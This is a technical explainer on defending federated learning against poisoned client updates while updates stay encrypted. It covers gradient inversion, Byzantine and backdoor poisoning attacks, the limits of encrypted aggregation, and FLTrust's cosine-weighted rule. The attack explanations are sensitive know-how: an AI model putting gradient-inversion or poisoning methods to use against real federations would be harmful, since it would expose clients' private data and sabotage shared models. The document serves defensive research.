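# Detecting poisoned gradients by cosine similarity when federated updates are encrypted

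## Federated learning, poisoned updates and encrypted aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. The clients may be a handful of hospitals or banks, or millions of phones. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only its update, which is the change that training produced. A central server combines the updates and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. By 2019 Google was using it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS 13, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

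Clients have a reason to encrypt their updates, because an update can reveal the private data it was computed from. But encryption makes it harder for the server to inspect updates for sabotage. One family of defences is designed to allow this inspection by comparing the directions of the updates while they stay encrypted.

### One training round

An update is a vector: an ordered list of numbers, one for each adjustable number (parameter) in the model. One small network for recognising handwritten digits in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, so every client sends a vector of that length in every round. Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps:

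1. The server selects clients. On phones it usually takes devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them into one.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

When the clients are phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. A federation of organisations may have only 2 to 100 clients. Most of them take part in every round, so a dishonest client has a chance to interfere each time.

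The combining in step 4 is normally a weighted average. Suppose client *k* holds *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* training examples and sends the vector *g<sub>k</sub>*. The server then replaces the model *w* with

*w* − *η* · Σ (*n<sub>k</sub>* / *n*) · *g<sub>k</sub>*

where *η* is a small step size. Here *g<sub>k</sub>* is a gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that client's data grows fastest, and the server steps the opposite way. This version, in which each client computes a single gradient per round, goes by the name FedSGD. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each client takes many small steps before it reports, and the server averages the resulting models. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Much of the later literature says "gradient" for either kind of update, although some attacks on privacy work only against the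 single-step kind.

Clients' data also differ. A phone holds its owner's photos and slang, and a hospital's records reflect its own patients. Statisticians call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Honest updates therefore point in different directions, which makes poisoned ones harder to spot.

### What an update gives away

McMahan and colleagues already noted in a footnote that if a model has one input for each word in the dictionary, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Neural networks mix their inputs more thoroughly, but attackers can often undo the mixing, which is called gradient inversion.

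In the simplest case, the server can recover a training example by division. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total on only if it is positive. Suppose that only one training example, *x*, activates a certain neuron. The gradient for that neuron's weights is then *c* · *x* for some number *c*, and the gradient for its bias is *c*, so dividing the first by the second gives *x*. If *x* = (3, 5) and *c* = 0.2, the server receives (0.6, 1.0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, and recovers (3, 5) exactly.

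Clients usually train on batches of examples, and when several examples activate the same neuron, the division returns a useless blend of them. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovers whatever examples it can and subtracts their contribution from the gradient. Some neurons that had responded to two examples then have only one left, so the division works on them too, and the process repeats. A server that only observed an honestly run round recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images and their labels in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photo collection.

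That result requires the network to begin with a fully connected layer and the clients to use FedSGD, and the experiments used a two-layer network with freshly randomised weights. By contrast, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judge recovery improbable for modern image models in realistic configurations, even when the update comes from a single image. They studied the other main kind of inversion, in which the attacker starts from a guessed image, computes the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match. Their conclusion does not cover servers that tamper with the model or attackers who have a generative model trained on similar data. It also covers only images, while *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks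 that recover the text behind language-model gradients and attacks that accumulate leakage over several rounds.

Tabular records may be more worrying than images. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local models might expose sensitive information through inversion, and the project got no extension. The image experiments do not cover tabular models like these, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi passively recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records. So the danger depends heavily on the model and the training procedure, and hiding the updates spares a hospital from having to assess it for each new model.

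### What a poisoned update can do

The case for inspecting updates rests on a theorem with a one-line proof. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) show that if a server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, such as an average, a single client can make the result equal any vector it likes. The client subtracts everyone else's weighted updates from the vector it wants, divides by its own weight, and sends the result as its update.

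Suppose a server averages updates from three equally weighted clients. Two honest clients send (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the attacker wants the average to be (−1, −1). The three updates must add up to (−3, −3). The honest two add up to (7, 7), so the attacker sends (−10, −10), and the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest average. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker has that knowledge. A less informed attacker can still shift the average a long way by sending one very large vector. A participant who may send anything, alone or together with others, is called Byzantine, a term from the study of faults in distributed computing.

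Poisoning attacks can be untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to perform badly overall. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as availability poisoning because it makes the model unusable. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to make particular mistakes but otherwise perform well, so that nobody notices. A backdoor is a targeted attack with a trigger. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, such as a small visual mark, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Some backdoors need no added mark, as in Avent and colleagues' example of a classifier that labels all green cars as birds.

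NIST notes that untargeted attacks on federated models usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. A backdoor can require less control. Avent and colleagues cite work in which a single poisoned round was enough, and other work in which attackers with 10 per cent of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors. However, most backdoors fade once the compromised clients stop taking part regularly.

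Attackers also differ in what they can control. In data poisoning, they corrupt a client's training data and let the ordinary training software compute the update. The standard example is label flipping, in which they swap correct labels for wrong ones. In model poisoning, they write the update themselves, so it need not resemble the result of any real training. Data poisoning is the weaker method. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites evidence that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until it has little effect, and *XFED* (2026) describes the effect of data poisoning on the global model's accuracy as minimal. Poisoned data does its damage through an update, so a defence that withstands arbitrary updates also covers poisoned data.

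The crude attack in the example would be easy to catch because (−10, −10) is very large and points the wrong way. Better attackers avoid such obvious signs. According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), harmful updates may keep plausible values, distances from the other updates, or directions and still degrade the model. A defence that checks only direction can therefore miss some of them. However, Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which several well-known poisoning attacks were much less effective under realistic training conditions.

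### Comparing directions

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, so both of these vectors have length √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the two lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The two honest clients' updates therefore have a cosine similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means that two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The attacker's update, (−10, −10), has an inner product of −70 with (3, 4) and a length of about 14.14, which gives a cosine of about −0.99. The calculation is the same for a model with a million parameters, except that the sums have a million terms.

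Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, cite several earlier works to support the claim that cosine similarity detects poisoned updates effectively. The measure is appealing partly because it reduces a huge vector to one number. But it ignores length. The vector (30, 40) scores a perfect 1 against (3, 4) although it is ten times as long and would dominate an average, so a scheme that relies on cosines also has to limit or standardise the lengths. Conversely, when data is non-IID, an honest client with unusual data can score low.

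### Computing on encrypted updates

The encryption schemes in this field use a pair of keys. The public key, which anyone may know, encrypts a number into an unreadable ciphertext, and only the secret key can decrypt it. With ordinary encryption, a server without the secret key can do little with ciphertexts except store them. Homomorphic encryption lets the server do arithmetic on ciphertexts, and decrypting the output gives the result of the same calculation on the original numbers.

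Paillier is an additive scheme. If E(*a*) is an encryption of *a*, multiplying E(*a*) by E(*b*) gives an encryption of *a* + *b*, and raising E(*a*) to a known power *k* gives an encryption of *k* · *a*. These operations are enough to compute a weighted average with known weights, but not to multiply two encrypted numbers. Paillier also works on whole numbers, so clients must scale and round their updates first, and they usually produce one ciphertext per parameter. For the digit-recognition network above, that means more than 1.6 million ciphertexts from each client in each round.

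Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, in calculations of any length. Each ciphertext contains a little random noise, which grows with every operation, fastest with multiplication, and eventually makes decryption fail. A procedure called bootstrapping reduces the noise but takes a lot of computation, so many systems skip it and fix in advance how many multiplications in a row they will need. The scheme most relevant to machine learning is CKKS, named after the initials of its four designers. It rests on the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, and adds or multiplies them all at once. Its results are approximate, much like ordinary computer arithmetic with decimals. Computing a cosine requires an inner product, which is a sum of products, so it matters a great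 deal that CKKS can multiply two encrypted numbers and Paillier can't.

Masking hides a number by adding a random one to it, which takes less computation than homomorphic encryption. Suppose two clients hold 5 and 7 and privately agree on the random number 100. One sends 5 + 100 = 105, the other sends 7 − 100 = −93, and the server adds them to get the correct total, 12. Real protocols draw the random numbers from an enormous range and let sums wrap around at the end of it, so a masked value on its own reveals nothing. Protocols that show the server only the total, whether by masks or by homomorphic encryption, perform secure aggregation.

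Masks also help when one party has ciphertexts and another has the secret key. The first party adds an encrypted random number to a ciphertext before sending it, so the key holder sees only the masked value after decrypting. The mask is removed later. Sometimes the first party multiplies the value by a random factor instead. Either way, each value needs a fresh mask. If the same random number is added to two secrets, anyone who sees both results can subtract them and learn the difference between the secrets.

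### Who might misbehave

An encryption scheme is secure only against certain parties doing certain things, and papers in this field use a few standard terms to specify which. A semi-honest party, also known as honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. The server that watched an honest round and recovered the ImageNet photos was semi-honest. A malicious party may do anything, including lying, dropping messages and inventing results. Parties collude when they pool what they know or coordinate what they send. Colluding clients can craft poisoned updates that support one another, and a server that colludes with the key holder can decrypt everything.

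The choice of key holder matters as much as the choice of encryption scheme. If the server that receives the updates also holds the secret key, encryption does not protect the clients from it. Avent and colleagues discuss giving the key to an outside party that does not collude with the server, or splitting it among several parties who must cooperate to decrypt, and they warn that federated systems often have no such trusted outsider. Wu and colleagues split the key between two servers and assume that at most one of them is corrupt. If one server is malicious, they still claim that honest clients' updates stay private, but they no longer guarantee that the aggregate is correct.

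Most of these designs are built for malicious clients and semi-honest servers. Wu and colleagues describe the conflict they face: defences against poisoning need to tell updates apart, which privacy tools are meant to prevent. Secure aggregation alone protects privacy but leaves the server unable to detect poisoning, because it cannot distinguish a total that includes a poisoned update such as (−10, −10) from any other total. The designs therefore have to remove poisoned updates from the average, or reduce their weight in it, without any party seeing an honest client's update.

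## Why most robust aggregation rules fail on encrypted or noisy updates

An aggregation rule combines the clients' updates into one change to the model. Averaging is the simplest rule, but a single Byzantine client can control the result. Robust rules limit the damage. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves such a limit for Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Whatever the attackers send, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates is at most a constant times the spread of the honest updates around that average. For the trimmed mean with 15 clients, 3 of them Byzantine, the constant is about 2.7.

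Almost every robust aggregation rule is hard to run directly on ciphertexts because it requires determining which of two numbers is larger, and homomorphic encryption supports only addition and multiplication.

### What each rule computes

Suppose four honest clients send (3, 4), (4, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 4), and a fifth client sends (−10, −10). The fifth client moves the average from (4, 3.75) to (1.2, 1). Averaging needs only sums and multiplication by known weights, so *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) considers only encryption schemes that support addition. Averaging also adds little computation. *SABLE* (Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier systems that averaged encrypted updates for models of 500,000 parameters with less than 1 per cent of extra computation.

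Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the update closest to its neighbours. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates, then scores each update by summing the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* is the largest number of Byzantine clients the rule must tolerate. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. With five clients and *f* = 1, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The update (4, 4) scores 2, the other honest updates each score 3 and the attacker's scores 730, so Krum selects (4, 4).

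The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The first entries of the five updates, in sorted order, are −10, 3, 4, 4 and 5, so their median is 4. The second entries also have a median of 4, so the result is again (4, 4). The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each parameter, but it drops the *f* largest and the *f* smallest and averages the rest, which gives about (3.67, 3.67). Both rules must sort once for every parameter in the model.

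The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The usual algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with an average of the updates, each weighted by the inverse of its distance from the current guess. Every repetition therefore involves square roots and divisions.

*AegisFL* (Chen, Qu and Xu, 2024) describes FLAME, a defence against backdoors. The server computes the cosine between every pair of client models and uses a clustering algorithm to discard those that point in unusual directions. It then measures how far each model has moved from the current global model and shrinks any change larger than the median distance to that median (clipping). Finally, it averages the remaining models and adds noise.

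Spectral rules stack the updates into a matrix and find the direction along which they differ most, called the leading singular vector. An update that lies far out in that direction is suspect. Finding the vector takes repeated multiplication and rescaling. Other rules evaluate each client's model on test data and reject those that perform badly.

The table shows which of these operations the two encryption schemes can perform without anyone decrypting an intermediate result. The last row is for comparing each client's update with one reference direction that the server knows.

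| Rule | What it computes | Paillier | CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A weighted sum | Yes | Yes |
| Krum | Squared distances for every pair, then the smallest ones | No | Distances yes, finding the smallest only by approximation |
| Coordinate-wise median | A sort for every parameter | No | Only by approximation, for every parameter |
| Trimmed mean | A sort for every parameter, then a sum | No | Only by approximation, for every parameter |
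| Geometric median | Distances, roots and divisions, many times over | No | Only by approximation, at every repetition |
| FLAME | Cosines for every pair, clustering, a median and clipping | No | Inner products yes, the rest only by approximation |
| Spectral rules | A leading singular vector | No | Products yes, the repeated rescaling only by approximation |
| Testing on data | The output of every client's model on examples | No | Only with polynomials in place of the network's non-linear steps |
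| Cosine with a known reference | One inner product and one length per client | Inner product yes, length no | Yes, apart from a final root and division |

### Why comparison is the obstacle

A calculation built from sums and products is a polynomial, and the graph of a polynomial is smooth. The sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, jumps at zero. On encrypted real numbers, a server can therefore only approximate it. Once it has the sign, it can find the larger of two numbers *a* and *b* with the formula

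max(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b* + (*a* − *b*) · sgn(*a* − *b*)) / 2

One way to approximate the sign is to apply the polynomial (3*x* − *x*³) / 2 repeatedly, which pushes any positive number below 1 towards 1 and any negative number above −1 towards −1. Starting from a difference of 0.1, it gives roughly 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. Each application takes two multiplications in a row, so this comparison takes sixteen. A difference of 0.01 needs about fourteen applications, or 28 multiplications. Better polynomials need fewer multiplications in a row, but comparing numbers that are close together always takes many.

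Under CKKS, longer chains of multiplications require larger, slower ciphertexts and, beyond some point, bootstrapping. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) uses "level" for the number of successive multiplications that a system allows for. Chen and colleagues' own system needs two levels. They criticise an earlier scheme for computing max(0, *x*) under CKKS because that single step requires a long chain and possibly bootstrapping.

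Sorting encrypted values takes many comparisons because the server cannot read the result of one to choose the next. Choffrut and colleagues therefore compare every pair of values. Chen and colleagues' experiments include 30 clients and a digit-recognition model with 101,770 parameters. At that size, a coordinate-wise median would take 435 comparisons per parameter, one for each pair of clients, or about 44 million per round. Packing 4,096 values into each ciphertext would reduce this to about 10,900 ciphertext comparisons, each requiring many successive multiplications. A sorting network, which is a fixed schedule of comparisons and swaps, needs fewer comparisons but performs more of them one after another, which lengthens the chain of multiplications.

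Chen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that computing the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean or the leading singular vector under CKKS was still a highly challenging open problem. They excluded rules that test each client's model, because those rules need unencrypted models.

Sorting a single encrypted list has since become more practical. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (2024) describes a method that copies the list so that one operation can compare every pair of entries. A full sort takes two rounds of comparison, and the method works best on lists of up to roughly a thousand entries. *AgentCrypt* (2025) reports that for 64 entries this method ran about ten times faster than sorting under TFHE, an encryption scheme designed for operations on single bits and small numbers. The method would suit Krum's scores or FLAME's median distance, where the server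 ranks one number per client. A coordinate-wise median would still need a separate ranking for each of the 101,770 parameters.

### Sorting very small whole numbers

Choffrut and colleagues ran the trimmed mean and the median entirely under encryption by giving up most of the numbers' precision and replacing CKKS with BGV, a related scheme that computes exactly on whole numbers. When only a few inputs are possible, a polynomial can give the exact answer for every one. For example, if the difference *x* between two numbers can only be −1, 0 or 1, then *x*(*x* − 1) / 2 equals 1 when *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. However, the polynomial's degree grows with the range of possible differences. Two-bit numbers have differences from −3 to 3 and need degree 6, while eight-bit numbers would need degree 510. Choffrut and colleagues split larger numbers into digits to keep the degree down.

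Their trimmed mean then works as follows for each parameter:

1. The clients round their values to between 2 and 4 bits and encrypt them.
2. The server compares every pair of values, and adds up the results for each value to get its rank.
3. Another polynomial turns each rank into 1 if it falls in the middle group and 0 if it is among the *f* highest or lowest.
4. The server multiplies each value by its 1 or 0 and adds up the products.
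5. The clients decrypt the sum and divide it by *n* − 2*f*, because division under encryption is impractical.

With 15 clients, 2-bit values and 79,510 parameters, one aggregation took 17.34 minutes on one core and 1.24 minutes on 16 cores. Training lasted 1,000 rounds, so aggregation alone would take about 12 days on one core or 21 hours on 16. An image model with 712,854 parameters and nine clients took about two minutes per round on 64 cores. Despite the coarse rounding, accuracy matched that of the same rule on unencrypted, full-precision updates under several attacks.

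A fully encrypted sort is possible for a few organisations with modest models, but the time it takes grows with the square of the number of clients. Moving from 5 to 15 clients made processing each parameter about ten times slower. The server can process only a random sample of 2*f* + 1 clients, which still guarantees an honest majority. With *f* = 3, this cut the time from 17.34 minutes to 2.61. The design also lets every client decrypt, so privacy holds only if no client colludes with the server.

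Choffrut and colleagues judged Krum even harder to encrypt than the trimmed mean. They expected it to require TFHE, which cannot pack many values into one ciphertext, so the server would have to extract the winning update one entry at a time. They put the practical limit for such methods at around 1,000 parameters. The newer CKKS ranking method weakens that argument because CKKS can rank the scores and also process thousands of an update's entries at once.

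### Revealing the result of a comparison

Most designs avoid the long polynomial by letting someone see a disguised intermediate value. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) does this to run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust (a rule that compares each client with a trusted reference) on CKKS ciphertexts. Several servers share the decryption key, and every update is multiplied by the same random factor *r*, which nobody knows in the clear. To compare two values *x* and *y*, the servers subtract the ciphertexts and jointly decrypt *r*(*x* − *y*), whose sign shows which value is larger.

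However, the servers learn the relative sizes of the gaps as well as their signs. If two decrypted differences are 2*r* and 6*r*, the second gap is three times the first, whatever *r* is. Kasyap and colleagues also add random offsets, but these have to be too small to change the order. In the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt such differences for every parameter.

Distances leak in a similar way. The design in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) splits updates into secret shares, random-looking pieces that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. The clients compute Krum's distances on the shares, but the server then decodes the distances to choose which clients to include. Choffrut and colleagues consider disclosing distances between honest clients a significant breach of privacy.

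*When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) avoids a full sort for the trimmed mean by subtracting the extreme values from the total and dividing by the number of values left. In the five-client example, the first entries add up to 6. Subtracting the extremes, −10 and 5, leaves 11, and dividing by 3 gives 3.67. Secure aggregation can supply the total, but the extremes must also be revealed, and some of them may belong to honest clients with unusual data.

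Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *Giskard*, move the comparison to the clients, who can see their own values. The protocol finds each median by counting. It announces a test value, every client reports 1 if its own number is no larger and 0 otherwise, and a secure protocol adds up the answers. For the numbers −10, 3, 4, 4 and 5, the search might begin with the range from −16 to 16:

- At most 0: one client, so the median is higher.
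- At most 8: five clients, so it is 8 or lower.
- At most 4: four clients, so it is 4 or lower.
- At most 2: one client, so it is higher than 2.
- At most 3: two clients, so it is higher than 3, and among whole numbers it must be 4.

No party computes a sign under encryption, and the protocol reveals only noisy counts. Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants, and it tolerates just under a quarter of them being Byzantine. But the protocol runs on secret shares held by small committees of participants, so it doesn't solve the open problem that Chen and colleagues described for CKKS.

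### Masked updates

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients often shares a random vector as long as the update. One client adds it as a mask and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. Until the masks cancel, every masked entry is equally likely to be any number in the allowed range.

When a random mask is added to an update, the server can still compute the cosine between the masked update and a reference direction, but the result depends only on the mask. Two unrelated random directions in *d* dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in size, which is 0.003 for 101,770 parameters, so honest and poisoned updates score about the same. Krum and the median also fail because they would be comparing random vectors. Multiplying a whole update by one secret positive number leaves its direction unchanged, so a defence based on cosines can tolerate that kind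 of mask. Additive masks cancel only when the updates are summed, which leaves the server with no individual updates to check.

### Noisy updates

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a published result by adding random noise to the calculation. A procedure *M* satisfies it with parameters *ε* and *δ* if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

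Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + *δ*

Smaller values mean stronger privacy. "One person's data" may mean a single record or everything a client holds. In the local version, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it, and the server can process the result without cryptography.

Suppose every true update has length 1 and each client adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation *s* to each of its *d* entries. The server has a clean reference direction *r*, also of length 1. For a client with true update *u* and noise *z*, the inner product is

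(*u* + *z*) · *r* = *u* · *r* + *z* · *r*

The first term is the true cosine. The second is the error, a sum of random numbers weighted by the entries of *r*. Its variance is *s*² times the sum of the squared entries, which is 1, so the error has standard deviation *s* regardless of how many parameters the model has.

Without a clean reference, the server has to compare one noisy client with another. If the other client has true update *v* and noise *w*, then

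(*u* + *z*) · (*v* + *w*) = *u* · *v* + *u* · *w* + *z* · *v* + *z* · *w*

The two middle terms each contribute an error of size *s*. The last term sums *d* products of independent random numbers. Each product has variance *s*⁴, so the sum has standard deviation *s*²√*d*. With *d* = 101,770 and *s* = 0.1, the error is 0.1 against a clean reference and about 3.2 between two clients. The true value can never exceed 1, so comparing clients with each other would be useless. Comparing an update with a clean reference would still separate a strongly aligned update from an opposed one.

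Dividing by the noisy lengths to get a cosine doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio, and it shrinks the scores. A noisy update has a length of about √(1 + *ds*²), or 32, so an honest client whose true cosine is 0.9 would score about 0.028. Noise also weakens limits on length, because a server that accepts honest noisy updates has to allow a length of 32, and an attacker who adds no noise can use all of that length for poison.

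The guarantee in *Fixing by Mixing* degrades for a related reason. It is proportional to the honest updates' spread, which was at most 1 for the original unit-length updates. Noise adds about *ds*² to that, or roughly 1,018 in this example.

And *s* = 0.1 may be optimistic. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise is

*s* = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25 / *δ*)) / *ε*

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the furthest that one person's data can move the result. With *ε* = 1, *δ* = 0.00001 and Δ = 1, it gives *s* of about 4.8. The error is then 4.8 against a clean reference and about 7,500 between two clients, so both comparisons fail. Averaging a client's scores over many rounds doesn't rescue them. Over *T* rounds it reduces the error by a factor of √*T*, but staying within the same total privacy budget takes about √*T* times as much noise in each round.

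Protecting single records takes less noise, because one record is only a small part of an update. In one experiment, Choffrut and colleagues capped gradients at a length of 0.3 and averaged them over batches of 25 examples. Their weakest privacy setting, with *ε* = 1.95 after 1,000 steps, corresponds to noise of 0.036 per entry, or 0.12 times the length of the longest possible update, which is close to the first example. For their model of 79,510 parameters, the formula gives an error of at least 0.12 against a clean reference and 4.1 between clients. Choffrut and colleagues report that their encrypted trimmed mean was more accurate than the same rule on noisy updates.

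Theoretical work supports this pessimism about local noise. Guerraoui and colleagues asked in 2021 whether differential privacy and Byzantine resilience "add up". Choffrut and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Allouah and colleagues for a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and privacy when a system must also withstand Byzantine clients. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023) examines the same conflict in networks without a central server. Touat and colleagues cite impossibility results for combining robust rules with local noise, and instead add noise to the counts after a secure protocol has combined the clients' answers.

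### Inspecting a noisy copy of the model

Encryption can also protect training while differential privacy protects inspection. In *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (October 2026), Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues proposed keeping the whole training process encrypted and inspecting only noisy copies of the global model. All the clients hold shares of the decryption key. For each inspection, the server copies the encrypted model and adds noise to the copy, and the clients jointly decrypt it. Training continues from the original, so the noise never accumulates in the model.

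They tested the idea on handwritten characters, with 100 clients, 5 of them selected in each of 500 rounds. With the stronger of two noise settings and a single release at the end, the model reached a test loss (a measure of error) of 1.09, compared with 2.37 when every client added noise to its own update. The estimated *ε* was 4.32, compared with 7.26. With weaker noise and an inspection after every round, the estimates were 8.43 and 9.13. The *ε* estimates are based on simulated attacks on the models, not proven bounds, so a stronger attack could raise them. The encryption was also simulated. Yıldırım and colleagues cite a report that training one small image model fully under encryption can take up to a week.

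An inspection can show that the shared model has stopped improving or performs badly on some kinds of input, but not which client is responsible, because the decrypted copy combines five clients' contributions with everything the model learned before. If the clients inspect every tenth round, up to 50 clients may have contributed since the last inspection. A client that attacks whenever the server selects it takes part in about 25 of the 500 rounds, so its presence might eventually correlate with bad rounds. By then its updates are already in the model, and a backdoor might never show up in an ordinary test. Yıldırım and colleagues assume that all participants follow the protocol, and leave anomaly detection to future work. Their method monitors training, but removing a poisoned update before aggregation still requires a check on each client.

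### What makes cosine similarity feasible

Computing a cosine takes only an inner product and two lengths, so nearly all of the work is addition and multiplication. With 30 clients and one reference direction, the server computes 30 inner products and 30 squared lengths under CKKS. A key holder can then decrypt these 60 numbers and use them with the length of the reference to do the remaining square roots, divisions and comparisons.

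If the clients scale their updates to length 1 and the reference is public, the cosine is an inner product with known numbers, which even Paillier can compute. Someone still has to check that the clients did the scaling.

Krum's distances are also easy to compute under CKKS, because the squared distance between *a* and *b* is ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2(*a* · *b*). Chen and colleagues obtain several similarity measures from inner products, lengths and averages, and pack the numbers so that each measure needs only one ciphertext multiplication. But Krum compares every pair of clients, while a reference direction requires one comparison per client. In Kasyap and colleagues' tests with 200 clients and 100,000 parameters, Krum generated 26.18 gigabytes of traffic, the trimmed mean 5.92 and FLTrust 0.53.

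A clean reference therefore saves computation and keeps the error from noisy updates at *s* instead of *s*²√*d*. But the defence then depends on that one vector, and attackers who can influence it can make poisoned updates score well.

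## Choosing the reference direction and the weighting rule

A defence based on cosine similarity needs a reference vector to compare the updates with, and a rule for turning each cosine into a weight in the average. Published designs use five kinds of reference vector.

| Reference direction | What the server needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| An update computed from a root dataset | Clean examples and a readable copy of the current model | The root dataset represents the clients' data |
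| The previous global update | Nothing new, but no such update exists in the first round | The first round was honest, and no later round went badly wrong |
| The coordinate-wise median | A sort for every parameter | Most clients are honest and broadly agree |
| The most suspicious update of the round | The previous global update and two cosines per client | The previous update was sound, and the worst-looking client resembles the other attackers |
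| All pairs of clients | One cosine per pair, or 4,950 for 100 clients | Usually, that most clients are honest and resemble one another |

Only a reference direction computed from a root dataset uses information from outside the group of clients. All others are computed from the clients' own updates, so attackers have some influence over them.

### FLTrust's rule

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed that the server collect a small clean dataset for the same task, the root dataset. They used 100 examples, few enough for staff to label by hand. A round then works like this:

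1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client trains on its own data. The resulting update, *g*<sub>0</sub>, is the reference.
2. The server computes the cosine between *g*<sub>0</sub> and each client's update *g<sub>i</sub>*. The cosine becomes the client's weight, except that a negative cosine counts as 0.
3. The server rescales every client's update to the length of *g*<sub>0</sub>.
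4. The server takes the weighted average of the rescaled updates and moves the model in that direction.

In symbols:

weight<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, cos(*g<sub>i</sub>*, *g*<sub>0</sub>))

global update = Σ weight<sub>*i*</sub> · (‖*g*<sub>0</sub>‖ / ‖*g<sub>i</sub>*‖) · *g<sub>i</sub>* / Σ weight<sub>*i*</sub>

If no client has a positive cosine, the formula divides by zero, so a working system has to skip that round.

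Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−10, 0). The plain mean is (−2.8, 0), so the attacker has reversed the model's movement. FLTrust's rule gives:

| Client sends | Cosine | Weight | Rescaled update | Weight × rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.48) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.64, −0.48) |
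| (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The last column adds up to (1.28, 0). Dividing by the total weight of 1.6 gives (0.8, 0), which is the average of the two honest updates.

Setting negative cosines to zero is important. If the server kept them, two attackers sending (−1, 0) would each have a weight of −1. The total weight would fall to −0.4, the weighted sum would be (3.28, 0), and the global update would be (−8.2, 0). When Cao and colleagues removed this step in a digit-recognition test, the model misclassified 28 per cent of test images without any attack and at least 90 per cent under every attack. With the full rule, the error rate stayed at 5 or 6 per cent.

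### Why the lengths need a check

In the example, direction alone was enough to exclude (−10, 0). Suppose the attacker instead sends (6, 8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the reference and so gets a weight of 0.6. Without rescaling, the global update would be about (2.22, 2.18), which is far longer than any honest update and almost 45 degrees away from the reference. With rescaling, (6, 8) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the global update is (0.75, 0.22).

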